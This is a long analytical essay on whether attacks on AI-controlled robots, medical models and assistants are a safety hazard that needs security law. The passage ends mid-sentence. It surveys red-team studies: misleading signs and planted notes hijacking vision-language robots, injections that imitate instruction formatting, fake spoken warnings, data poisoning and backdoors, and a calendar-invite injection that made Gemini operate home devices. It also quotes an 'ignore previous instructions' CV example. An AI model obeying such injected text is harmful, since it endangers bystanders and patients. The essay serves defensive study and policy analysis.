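# Whether the vulnerability of AI systems to attack is a safety hazard that calls for security law

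## Safety, security and the ways an AI system can be attacked

An AI system is software that infers from its input what to produce, such as a label, a forecast, text or the movement of a motor. Many now control machines that operate near people, indoors and on roads, and most of those machines connect to a network. An attacker may therefore be able to make one do something that neither its maker nor its owner intended. The victim usually loses money or privacy, but when the machine can hurt someone, computer security also becomes a matter of physical safety. Engineers and lawmakers have mostly handled security and safety separately.

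On 24 May 2024, a robot vacuum belonging to Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, started making a noise like a broken radio signal. According to ABC News' *Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs* (2024), he opened the app and saw that a stranger was using the vacuum's live camera and remote control. He changed his password and restarted the machine, but it began moving again almost at once, and a voice shouted racist abuse from its speaker in front of his 13-year-old son. The same day, someone used another vacuum of the same model, the Ecovacs Deebot X2, to chase a dog in a Los Angeles home. ABC News reported no injuries.

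Even if Swenson's vacuum had passed every safety test a regulator could set, the stranger would still have got in. The tests could have shown correctly that the battery stays cool, the brushes stop when someone lifts the machine, and the sensors keep it off the stairs.

### Safety and security, hazard and vulnerability

Safety means freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to people's life or health, whatever the cause. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft technical standards, has nearly the same definition, but also counts damage to property and the environment as harm. Under the guide, a safe product protects its user against recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm, though people often misread "safe" as meaning protection from every hazard. A product can therefore stop counting as safe when people learn of a danger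 that nobody had considered.

Security means protecting a system against deliberate interference, misuse or theft. Safety concerns what happens to people, so the two overlap when an attack on a system hurts someone, as when an intruder drives a robot vacuum under the feet of a person coming downstairs. Either can also fail without the other, as when a badly designed battery catches fire or someone steals a customer list.

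People confuse safety and security partly because of language. According to Electropedia (2013), the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, many languages have only one word for both, such as German *Sicherheit*. Even English-speaking specialists disagree on the boundary. In *SoK*, a review of robots that run on large AI models, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) count a robot's reliability under "failure-inducing conditions" as security, even without an attacker, and treat safety as the physical consequence of security and privacy risks. That usage suits a catalogue of everything that can go wrong with a robot, but it is less useful for law, where it often matters whether a person caused the failure on purpose.

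A hazard is a potential source of harm to people, and a vulnerability is a weakness in a system that an attacker can exploit. An attack becomes dangerous to people when a vulnerability gives the attacker control over a hazard. Either can exist without the other, as with a kitchen knife, which has no vulnerability in this sense, and a smart light bulb with a weak password, which poses hardly any hazard. The vacuum's hazards are its moving weight at ankle height and its battery, and they exist whether or not anyone attacks it. One of its known vulnerabilities was in the four-digit PIN that guarded the camera and the remote control. Two researchers had shown in December 2023 that only the phone app checked the PIN, not the robot or the company's server, so anyone who could send commands without the app could skip it. Ecovacs blamed the intrusion on passwords stolen from other websites, and ABC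 News could not establish how the intruder got in.

The difference between faults and attacks affects how engineers measure risk. The ISO/IEC guide defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A maker can estimate the probability of an ordinary fault, such as a battery failure, by testing a sample until some fail. An attack has no failure rate to measure, because an intruder can choose the moment when someone is on the stairs, and a flaw that nobody exploited for years may attract many attackers in the week after someone publishes it. Drafters following the guide should also allow for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning unintended use that follows from readily predictable human behavior, but this concept is aimed at users such as children and elderly people. It is much less clear whether it covers a hostile outsider. The European Commission took up the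 wider problem in a 2020 report on safety and liability.

### Four routes of attack

The oldest route of attack is through an ordinary software flaw, which is a mistake in the conventional code around the AI model, such as a missing password check. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, came across one when he tried to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller. Azdoufal extracted the security token that identified him as the vacuum's owner, and DJI's servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries (Lichtenberg, 2026, in Fortune). An attacker who exploits this kind of flaw needs network access to the device or the servers that control it, but doesn't need to know anything about the AI model.

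An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. The usual example is a stop sign with a few stickers on it, which a human driver still recognizes but a car's vision model classifies as a speed limit sign. The model uses the brightness values of an image to compute a score for each possible label, then outputs the label with the highest score. The attacker looks for a change to the image that is small enough for people to ignore but makes "speed limit" score higher than "stop".

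An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate how to change each pixel of an image to fool it. Without a copy, he can submit test images and observe the model's outputs, which typically takes fewer than 1,000 queries according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). He can also practise on a substitute model, since alterations that fool one model frequently fool another. After this preparation, he needs only a place in the camera's line of sight to carry out the attack, with no password or network connection.

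Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. It can require very little access to the system. Suppose a spam filter has learned from 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, and the word "invoice" appears in 20 of the spam messages and 100 of the legitimate ones. The word is five times as common in legitimate mail, so the filter treats it as a sign that a message is legitimate. An attacker then sends 200 junk messages that all contain "invoice". The recipients correctly mark them as spam, and the filter retrains. The word now appears in 220 of 1,200 spam messages, about 18%, against 10% of legitimate ones, and legitimate invoices start going to the junk folder. Real filters weigh many words together, but Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that work on the same principle.

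An attacker who poisons a model needs access to its training data, but this may not require a break-in. Anyone can send an email that might end up in training data, and anyone can edit some of the public web pages from which developers collect text and images. A subtler form of poisoning plants a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, that the trigger can be a cue in the robot's surroundings. A backdoor attacker therefore needs access first to the training data and later to what the model sees or reads.

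Prompt injection means placing text or images in what an AI system reads so that the system treats them as instructions. It affects large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which receive instructions and data as a single stream of text. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who uses such a model to score job applications. One candidate adds hidden text to a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The candidate does not need an account on the recruiter's system, only a way to put text where the model will read it. For an email assistant or a web-browsing agent, that could be any incoming message or web page.

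A vulnerability is AI-specific if replacing the model with fixed rules would remove it, although the replacement might have other weaknesses. The flaw in DJI's server was an ordinary software flaw, because it would have exposed the same vacuums if each had followed a timetable programmed by hand. The misread stop sign, the poisoned filter and the manipulated CV screener are AI-specific, because they all depend on a model that learned its behavior from data or takes instructions in ordinary language.

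Attackers can combine routes. Someone who breaks into a company's servers through an ordinary flaw may find the training data there. Gong and colleagues stress that robots that run on AI models have all the older software problems as well as the new ones.

### Why a patch usually closes only the ordinary flaw

A conventional patch usually works because an engineer can find the mistake and correct it, which stops that attack. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes how anyone with a digital certificate taken from one Shark vacuum could send commands to other people's vacuums, because the maker had given each certificate far too many permissions. SharkNinja corrected this on its own cloud service in July 2026, and owners had nothing to install. DJI also repaired its servers, according to a February 2026 post quoted in Popular Science's *Man accidentally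 gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. Ecovacs said that it had fixed the PIN problem, but Dennis Giese, one of the researchers who exposed it, told ABC News that the fix was not good enough. That was a shortcoming in one company's repair, since a server can check a PIN.

The misread stop sign has no comparable line of code to correct, because the error comes from the same learned numbers that let the model classify thousands of other signs correctly. Developers can retrain the model on altered images with the right labels, which makes it harder to fool but takes computing time and usually reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Another technique has the model classify many noisy copies of an image and uses the most common answer. This provides a mathematical guarantee, but only for some images and only for changes below a certain size. Detecting altered images in order to reject them is about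 as hard as classifying them correctly, so developers can't easily avoid the problem that way. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that building a model that resists such inputs without losing accuracy remains an open problem. Ma and colleagues add that attacks that alter the physical surroundings can keep working across software updates.

The difficulty with poisoned data is finding the damage. The developer has to identify the attacker's emails and retrain the filter without them, because deleting them from the archive does not remove what the filter has already learned from them. Crude poisoning is noticeable because it lowers overall accuracy. One early defense tests each training example and discards it if the model performs worse with it than without it. A backdoor can evade this kind of check because it barely changes performance on ordinary inputs.

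Prompt injection may be the hardest of these attacks to prevent. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database carries it out. Programmers solved that by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database can never mistake one for the other. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next fragment of text from everything before it, whoever wrote it. Filters that look for suspicious phrases help little, since an attacker can always reword. David C thinks the problem may never go away entirely, and there has been little sign since then that it has. In June 2026, Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security organization,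 still called it an "unresolved problem".

Developers can limit the consequences of an attack. David C recommends safeguards outside the model that hold whatever the model produces, and repeats a rule of thumb that a model reading something from an outsider should have no more powers than that outsider. The same reasoning applies to machines. A motor that physically cannot exceed walking pace stays slow even if the model controlling it misreads a road sign. ISO/IEC likewise rank inherently safe design above guards, and guards above warnings to the user. But makers have to take most of these decisions before the product goes on sale. A legal duty to supply updates would have helped the owners of hacked vacuums a good deal, but would do much less about the misread stop sign.

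### Three kinds of law

Criminal law forbids the intrusion, but it applies to the intruder, whom the victim may never identify. Laws that regulate the companies that make, sell or run the system matter more here.

Product safety law mainly binds manufacturers, and to a lesser degree importers and sellers. To prevent harm, products must meet certain requirements before sale, and authorities can order a recall if a product later proves dangerous. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the European Union's AI Act builds on this tradition. The Act's main product requirements apply to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those in medical devices.

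Cybersecurity law imposes duties on the makers of connected products and the organizations that run important networks and services. It too acts mostly before harm, by requiring precautions such as access controls and updates, although duties to report an attack begin only after one occurs. Its purpose includes protecting people as well as machines and data. Nolte and colleagues note that the EU's Cybersecurity Act defines cybersecurity to include protecting the people whom cyber threats affect.

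Liability law applies after harm has occurred, when an injured person seeks compensation from a maker, seller or operator. Under fault-based liability, the claimant must prove carelessness or intent. Strict liability removes that requirement, but a claimant suing over a product must normally still show that it was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety a person is entitled to expect or the law requires.

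If a hijacked vacuum had caused someone in Swenson's house to fall down the stairs, product safety law would have governed whether the machine should have been on the market, cybersecurity law whether the server should have checked the PIN, and liability law who paid the hospital bill. How well these laws would have worked depends on three questions. Can attacks on AI systems endanger people, and how often? Does the law class that danger as a safety risk, a security risk or both? Is the danger serious enough to justify binding security duties, or new rules on who pays?

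## How an attack on an AI system can injure someone

An attack on an AI system injures someone only if several things happen. The attacker has to reach the system through a network, its training data, or the images or sounds it processes. The attack has to change the system's output, and a machine or a person has to act on that output without an independent safeguard stopping the action in time. Someone also has to be close enough, or ill enough, for the action to hurt them. An attack that fails at any of these steps may still cause financial loss.

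A delivery robot might find its way along hospital corridors with a camera and an AI model. If a visitor tapes a misleading sign to the wall, the model may output a command to drive on when it should stop, and the robot may drive toward a patient on crutches. The hospital and the maker have several chances to prevent an injury. A porter could take the sign down. The maker could train the model to disregard writing on walls, limit the motors to a slow walking pace, or fit a bumper that cuts the power on contact. A nurse who sees the robot coming could press its emergency stop. Even if all of these safeguards failed, a light robot at low speed might only startle the patient.

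The probability of injury is the product of the probabilities of each step, given that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sign produces the wrong command in 90% of attempts and that the bumper fails in 1% of collisions. The robot then pushes on into the patient in 0.9 × 0.01 of attempts, or about nine in a thousand, so measuring only the 90% doesn't give the probability of injury. The low result is reassuring only if the attack doesn't affect the bumper. An intruder who controls the computer that reads the bumper can ignore its signal, which raises the failure rate from 1% to 100%. A safeguard that rarely fails in ordinary use may therefore give very little protection against an attacker who can tamper with it.

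*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026), a survey that draws on more than 500 papers, describes how an error spreads inside a machine. A misclassified object leads to flawed reasoning, then to an unsafe plan and a dangerous movement. The survey lists a possible danger for each type of attack, such as collisions for attacks on planning. Most experiments, however, show only that an attacker can change a system's output. Researchers argue for the remaining steps, up to the collision, without testing them.

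### Signs and notes that a machine can read

Robots increasingly use vision-language models, which are language models that take images as well as text. These models can interpret scenes their developers never anticipated, and they can also read any writing in them. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) built a program that searches for misleading signs to show these robots. The attacker doesn't touch the robot or its network, but must be able to place a sign in the camera's view, test signs on the model beforehand, and know the operator's standing instructions to the model. Assuming that the attacker knows these instructions is generous, though they do sometimes leak.

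The researchers tried the signs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and on InternVL, a smaller model that anyone can download. The tasks were to pick a roof for a drone's emergency landing, find a particular car from the air, and choose a driving action from photographs of real streets. The table gives the share of outputs that matched the attacker's choice, on images that the program had not used to design the signs.

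| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Finding a car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |

The columns without a sign show that InternVL gave the attacker's preferred driving command in a third of cases even when nobody was attacking it, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. A model that unreliable should not be driving a vehicle. GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes without a sign but was much easier to mislead, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better ability to read text.

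Their most complete test of this chain used a flight simulator. A drone had to choose between two neighboring roofs, one clear and one strewn with debris. It landed on the clear roof every time when there was no sign, but when the other roof had a sign, it landed among the debris in 92% of runs, even though its height, its angle and the light kept changing as it flew. The experiment covered every step from reading the sign to completing the maneuver, but it took place in a virtual city with nobody on the roof, and it did not test whether a separate obstacle sensor would have prevented the landing.

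A physical test used a small robot car in a university corridor with a second robot parked in its path, so the right command was to stop. Given photographs from the car's camera, GPT-4o wrongly gave the command to go ahead 4% of the time without a sign, 88% with a printed sign on the parked robot, and 92.5% with the sign beside it. InternVL's error rate rose from 17% to 54% with the sign on the robot and 42% with it beside the robot. In one case, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned a possible collision but still recommended moving forward because of the sign. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, the team also overrode the car's navigation while it was driving itself. This laboratory test used general-purpose models on a research vehicle, without the automatic braking or human driver that might save someone in front of a real car.

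Attackers who write their own notes seem to succeed less often. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, put 20 different printed notes on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort plastic fruit and vegetables into baskets. They ran 5,670 trials, including some with a harmless note for comparison. The attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time against GPT-4o, 29.4% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% against Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. The lower rates may reflect the lack of a computer search for effective signs, or the different task. Samarakoon and colleagues worry about an arm that suddenly extends toward someone nearby, but they measured only the choice of basket. The models received still photographs and returned written plans, which no arm carried out.

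The researchers also tried three simple defenses: telling the model to ignore any writing in the scene, having it check its plan in a second pass, and masking the text before the model saw the image. All three substantially reduced the attack's success rate, but they have a drawback for robots that need to read. A robot that fetches medicine, for example, has to read the label on the box, where an attacker can also write.

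### Why the largest models were not the safest

Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, found no pattern of these attacks becoming less effective as models grew. He simulated a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot common in research, and had it use a camera to read its orders from labels. The legitimate order sent the robot to one zone, and altered labels added an order to go to another. He counted an attack as successful if the robot set off for the wrong zone. One version of the attack openly cancelled the original order. Two others imitated the formatting that separates a developer's instructions from ordinary text. Dorzhiev ran each version 100 times on each of five language models.

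| Model | Parameters (learned numbers) | Open countermand | Imitated formatting, version 1 | Imitated formatting, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n | about 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | about 284 billion | 99% | 93% | 61% |

The smallest model and the 70-billion-parameter model failed every time, while two models of intermediate size never followed the open countermand. Dorzhiev attributes this resistance to how developers trained the models to follow instructions. On his account, a model trained on many examples of people openly telling it to drop its orders learns to disregard such phrases, whatever its size. That training doesn't protect against a message that avoids the familiar phrases and copies the formatting of a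 legitimate instruction, and both resistant models failed against such messages in every run. Dorzhiev did not test this explanation. He also had only one model of each size, from different developers with different training, so the results can't rule out that size helps when everything else is equal, but they do show that a larger model still needs to be tested.

Another reason not to expect much protection from a model's size alone is that the attack depends on the model reading text accurately and acting on it, and larger models are generally better at both. GPT-4o's results in the sign experiments are consistent with this.

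Dorzhiev set the models' randomness as low as it would go and repeated the same message across the hundred runs, which is why nearly every cell is close to 0% or 100%. The exception is DeepSeek's 61%, which had been 100% in a sample of five. About 15% of DeepSeek's runs counted as failures only because the server answered too slowly, so the model's real susceptibility may be higher than 61%. The runs show how consistently a model responds to one message, but they give little evidence of how many other messages would work.

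Dorzhiev also built a filter to screen messages before they reached the model that controlled the robot. It stopped all the attacks it had rules for. Of 570 attempts using 19 disguised messages, 30 for each message, 58 (10.2%) got through. All 58 came from two messages, which worked 30 and 28 times, so the average understates the risk from an attacker who finds either one and uses only that.

In a further test he fed the robot false distance readings indicating that obstacles surrounded it, and the DeepSeek model turned or stopped the robot as he intended in all 90 runs. This attack requires access to the robot's internal network, and Dorzhiev concedes that anyone with that access could usually command the motors directly. The attack is still interesting because of its effect on safeguards. Some monitors allow a movement if the AI model has approved it, and here the model approved movements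 in response to obstacles that did not exist. To catch the error, a monitor would need its own sensor that the attacker could not feed false data.

The experiment ran entirely in software, without a physical robot. A robot can also enter the wrong zone without injuring anyone, and the experiment did not measure whether an injury would follow.

### False alarms that stop a robot

People who work near robots expect them to stop when somebody shouts a warning. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) examines what happens when the warning is fake. The attacker only needs the robot's microphone to pick up a few words of ordinary safety language, for instance from a cheap hidden speaker. The model's makers want it to stop for warnings, so the attacker doesn't have to trick it into breaking a rule.

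The experiment used a simulated household robot. At each decision, the model received a computer-generated picture of a room, a transcript of what the microphone had picked up and a task such as fetching a baby's bottle, and had to choose an action. Steinberg and Gal tested 15 phrases on four models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL-32B. They repeated the tests under seven sets of standing instructions. In one set, the model was to trust whatever the microphone picked up. The other six were meant to limit the damage.

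Under the trusting instructions, the five most effective phrases stopped the robot in 45% to 84% of trials, depending on the model. Without a false warning, the robots stopped for no reason in fewer than 0.5% of trials. Two different warnings generally worked better than the same one twice. With Qwen, they stopped the robot in 90% of trials, compared with 46% for a repeated warning. Three different warnings stopped Gemini in 98.3% of trials. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat separate warnings as independent evidence of the same emergency, as a sensible safety engineer would, although here the warnings came from the same attacker. The models were also more likely to stop for an alleged danger that no camera could see, such as a fault inside a motor, than for one that the picture could contradict.

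A model's result on one test can be a poor guide to its result on another. Qwen followed printed notes in only 5% of the sorting trials, but it stopped for the most effective spoken warnings in 84% of trials. A maker who had tested it only with printed notes would have considered it the safe choice.

Telling the model not to trust what it hears cut the average rate of full stops from 67.6% to 11.7%, but all four models then responded to fewer than 7% of real hazards. With Qwen, the robot mostly kept acknowledging the warnings instead of freezing, but it still didn't get on with its task, so some kind of disruption occurred in 98% of trials. Part of that was a side effect of the defense, since the model often stalled even without a false warning. The false warnings added about 32 percentage points. None of the seven sets of instructions stopped the attack while leaving the response to real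 hazards intact.

Removing much of the model's safety training did not help either. Steinberg and Gal found that a version of Qwen altered this way stopped about as often as the original (14.5% against 13.8% across all phrases and defenses). They conclude that the weakness comes from the model's general tendency to follow instructions.

Most of these attacks would cause only delay, because a stopped robot is usually safe, but some could lead to injury. An attacker with a speaker in the room could often unplug the machine instead, as Steinberg and Gal acknowledge, although someone who broke into an online speech-recognition service could stop many robots at once. One of the simulated tasks was to take a walker to a resident, who might try to manage without it if the robot never arrived. Staff who have dealt with twenty false alarms may ignore the next one. The most direct danger is that an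 owner who tires of false alarms may defend against them by setting the robot to ignore voices, in which case it will also ignore someone shouting because the arm has trapped their hand.

That dilemma arises because one language model has to process the warning, judge whether it is genuine and decide what the robot does next. A red button wired to the motors requires no such judgment. Steinberg and Gal recommend safeguards like this outside the model, and a separate system that checks who is speaking, but they did not build or test any of them. They studied only the model's decisions in simulation, with no physical robot and no person at risk.

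### A humanoid within Bluetooth range

An attacker who can take over the robot's computer needs none of these tricks. On 27 August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published a way to do this to the EDU version of Unitree's G1, a humanoid robot. *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability list of Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, says that an attacker within radio range could gain complete control without pairing with the robot or knowing a password. INCIBE rates the flaw as high severity. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that control extended to the computer that runs the robot's movement, cameras and speakers.

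This was an ordinary software flaw. The robot accepted setup messages from strangers, and Unitree's cloud service would give a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot. Unitree added an ownership check in July 2026, before Laflamme published.

The software on the robot took longer to fix. On 28 August, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported that Unitree had published no guidance confirming which version would fix the problem, so owners did not know what to install. Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. It reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it. He also says that a hacked G1 could infect another within range, which he tried with two robots in one room. It is unknown whether the attack would spread through a warehouse full of them.

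Other researchers had already disclosed a separate Bluetooth flaw in September 2025. It affected the G1 as well as another humanoid and two robot dogs from the same company. According to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, an attack using this flaw could also spread between robots.

This case starts with stronger evidence than the experiments on signs and false warnings, because Laflamme took over a commercial robot rather than a simulated one. He showed that an attacker could reach the robot and control the computer that moves it. He did not show what happens when someone uses that control against a bystander, how hard the robot can strike, or whether anything in its hardware would prevent an injury.

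A takeover can disable a system's safeguards along with everything else. A speed limit in a robot's main software protects people if the robot misreads a sign, but not if an intruder rewrites that software. To guard against an intruder, the limit has to be somewhere the intruder can't change it, such as in the motor or its gearing. An emergency stop sent over the network is vulnerable too. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes three flaws in the controller app of the Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces and security teams use. One let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi steer it and send it commands, including the emergency stop, without logging in. Another let an attacker on the local network cut off the real operator and prevent them from taking back control, so the operator's on-screen stop button would no longer work. INCIBE's advisory listed no fix.

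Attacks can also defeat software that exists only to prevent collisions. In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) made all seven types of collision-avoidance filter they tested fail in simulation and on a real G1 robot.

A physical switch that cuts the power avoids most of this, and it is hard to improve on for a wheeled robot. But a humanoid needs working motors to stay upright, so cutting the power may make it fall on the person it was about to hit.

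### When a doctor or patient acts on the output

Some medical AI systems have no moving parts and only produce descriptions or recommendations. An attack on such a system injures someone only if a clinician or patient relies on the output, and that same person is also the safeguard most likely to stop the attack.

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested whether hidden text in medical images could make a model overlook cancer. The images came from 18 patients with confirmed, clearly visible tumors and included scans, photographs of skin, endoscopy pictures and tissue samples. The 594 attacks placed instructions in the accompanying text, in the image or in an earlier image. Some of the writing was so faint or small that a person would probably not notice it.

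| Model | Tumors missed, no attack | Tumors missed, attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Even without an attack, these general-purpose models missed between a sixth and two-fifths of obvious tumors, so no hospital should have relied on any of them alone. All four models are now old. Having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer did not protect GPT-4o, Claude 3 or Reka Core. Instructing the models to behave ethically helped only Claude 3.5, for which the attack success rate fell from 64.8% to 27.8%.

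A tampered scan could plausibly enter a hospital, since patients often bring scans from outside clinics, sometimes on a disc. But the study was entirely simulated, and no doctor saw the AI's answers. Clusmann and colleagues recommend that people double-check critical decisions. How much this helps depends on how the hospital uses the system. A radiologist who examines every scan before reading the AI's report has a good chance of seeing the tumor. If the hospital uses AI to decide which scans a radiologist looks at first, the scan with the hidden instruction may be examined last.

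Surgery leaves less time to check an AI system's answers. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (2026), Zhang, Qadir and colleagues tested four models on 100 short clips of operations, with eight tasks such as spotting a needle, a polyp or bleeding. When misleading text stayed on screen throughout the clip, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate model, and from 65% to 24% for OpenAI's o4-mini-high. Text that appeared only briefly lowered accuracy less.

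In a closer look at bleeding, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized it in all ten clips without an attack and in 77% of assessments with one. The attack also led Qwen 2.5-VL to report bleeding where there was none. On clips without bleeding, it correctly reported none in 70% of assessments without an attack, and in only 3% when the text claimed there was bleeding. When the researchers had the models assess the color, flow, source and quantity of the blood before deciding whether there was bleeding, those assessments already contained the errors. Asking a model to explain its answer is therefore a poor way to detect the attack, because the explanation may be wrong in the same way.

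These were recorded clips, not live surgery. In a real operation, the surgeon sees the same video and would probably notice heavy bleeding whatever the software reported. A sponge left behind would be easier to miss, because a system that counts sponges is meant to relieve people of counting them.

An attacker can also corrupt a medical model before anyone uses it. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in a training dataset. According to NYU Langone Health, corrupting 0.001% of the training data was enough to raise the risk of medical harm significantly. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that the poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on the usual tests. A hospital that chose a model by its test scores would therefore not detect the poisoning.

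A separate check on the model's answers does better than the standard tests. *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, a news report on the same work, says this check could catch around nine-tenths of the harmful content. PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US government patient-safety site, notes that the attack was simulated. The researchers did not poison a model that doctors were using, and the study does not show whether a doctor would have acted on the false answers.

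Another 2025 paper, *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, found similar weaknesses using real patient data. Both open and proprietary models gave manipulated answers about prevention, diagnosis and treatment. Poisoned examples again barely lowered general performance.

Patients who ask a chatbot for medical advice have no clinician to check the answer. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) ran 12 scripted consultations three times on each of three inexpensive commercial models, with and without an attack, for a total of 216 conversations. The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 conversations with an attack (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 without one. In 69.4% of the attacked conversations, the bad advice persisted two turns later, after the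 patient had asked about safety.

Five clinicians graded the scenarios by how much harm the advice could do. One of the worst was recommending thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea. Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend it in all three attempts, while the two other models recommended it every time. Lee and colleagues then tried the thalidomide scenario on more capable models, simulating malicious code in the patient's browser that altered her message before it reached the chatbot. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in five out of five attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four out of five. Fifteen attempts on one scenario are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that the weakness was not confined to less capable models.

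Advice to take red ginseng is probably more dangerous in practice than the more alarming advice to take thalidomide. A patient normally can't get thalidomide unless a prescriber and a pharmacist make the same mistake as the chatbot. Red ginseng, which the attacks promoted successfully in all 45 attempts, needs no prescription, so only the patient or a relative would be there to question the advice. The clinicians rated it as highly harmful for someone with blood in their stool. A patient who takes ginseng for that and puts off seeing a doctor may have an untreated cancer. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show how many people would have followed the advice.

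### A calendar invitation that opens the windows

An attack on a home assistant can cause both kinds of harm, because the same AI model that answers questions can also operate equipment. In August 2025, Nassi, Cohen and Yair demonstrated an attack on Google's Gemini that hid a prompt injection in a calendar invitation. Gemini treated the injection as an instruction when it read the user's calendar, which let the researchers open the windows in an apartment, turn on the boiler and switch off the lights.

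Unlike most of the medical and robot experiments, this attack targeted a deployed consumer product, and an outsider's message led to a physical change in somebody's home. The outsider didn't need a password or a flaw in the windows or the boiler. Those devices accepted the commands because they were valid and came from an assistant that the owner had authorized, so a product safety test of the boiler would have found nothing wrong.

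The researchers did not show that any of this would hurt someone, and usually it wouldn't. A boiler normally has its own thermostat, which keeps it from overheating whether or not the command to switch on was genuine. Lights have no equivalent safeguard, so if they go out while an elderly person is on the stairs, the only remaining protection is a handrail. An open window might be a nuisance in one home and a serious danger in another where a toddler lives on the fourth floor, and the assistant cannot reliably distinguish the two.

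Google says it has fixed the specific flaws, according to Android Authority (2025). Particle.news' *Google Reinforces Gemini Defenses After Calendar Invite Promptware Attack* lists the new safeguards, which include software that looks for suspicious instructions and a requirement that the user confirm sensitive actions. The confirmation requirement is more robust because it can stop an attack that the software fails to recognize, provided Google has classed the action as sensitive and the user reads the request before approving it.

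## How common and how serious the danger is

Experiments can show that an attack works, but not how often anyone attempts it outside a laboratory. The obvious measure of the danger would be a count of injuries that investigators have traced to attacks, but most available figures count other things, usually flaws.

### What a count of flaws can show

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of known flaws in robots, drones and the AI software they use. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported the database's first figures, which cover data up to 16 November. Attackers could exploit 897 of the 1,134 assessed flaws (79.1%) over a network or from nearby, for instance by Bluetooth. Only 8 require someone to touch the hardware. The other 229 presumably require some existing access to the machine, such as a user account.

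Of these records, 255 concern robots. An attacker could exploit 167 of them (65.5%) over a network without logging in or needing the user to do anything. The community found confirmed evidence of a fix for only 127 (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software. It judged that 81 (31.8%) could have serious physical effects, but stressed that this was its own analysis and not a count of proven attacks.

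A flaw with no confirmed fix may still have been fixed, since a maker can repair its servers without announcing it. The most worrying flaws would be those that are dangerous, unfixed and exploitable by a stranger without a login. These percentages don't show how many such flaws there are, because the 81 dangerous flaws could include many of the unfixed ones or hardly any.

The people behind the database also have a commercial interest in the subject. The security company VicOne helped to build it, and researchers from VicOne's LAB R7 organize the community's hacking village, according to *robotichackingcommunity*, the community's profile on the hacking-contest site CTFtime. VicOne (2026) markets itself as a leader in cybersecurity for "Physical AI". Outsiders can check the number of records, so this interest is little reason to doubt it, but the figure of 81 depends on judgment and deserves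 more caution.

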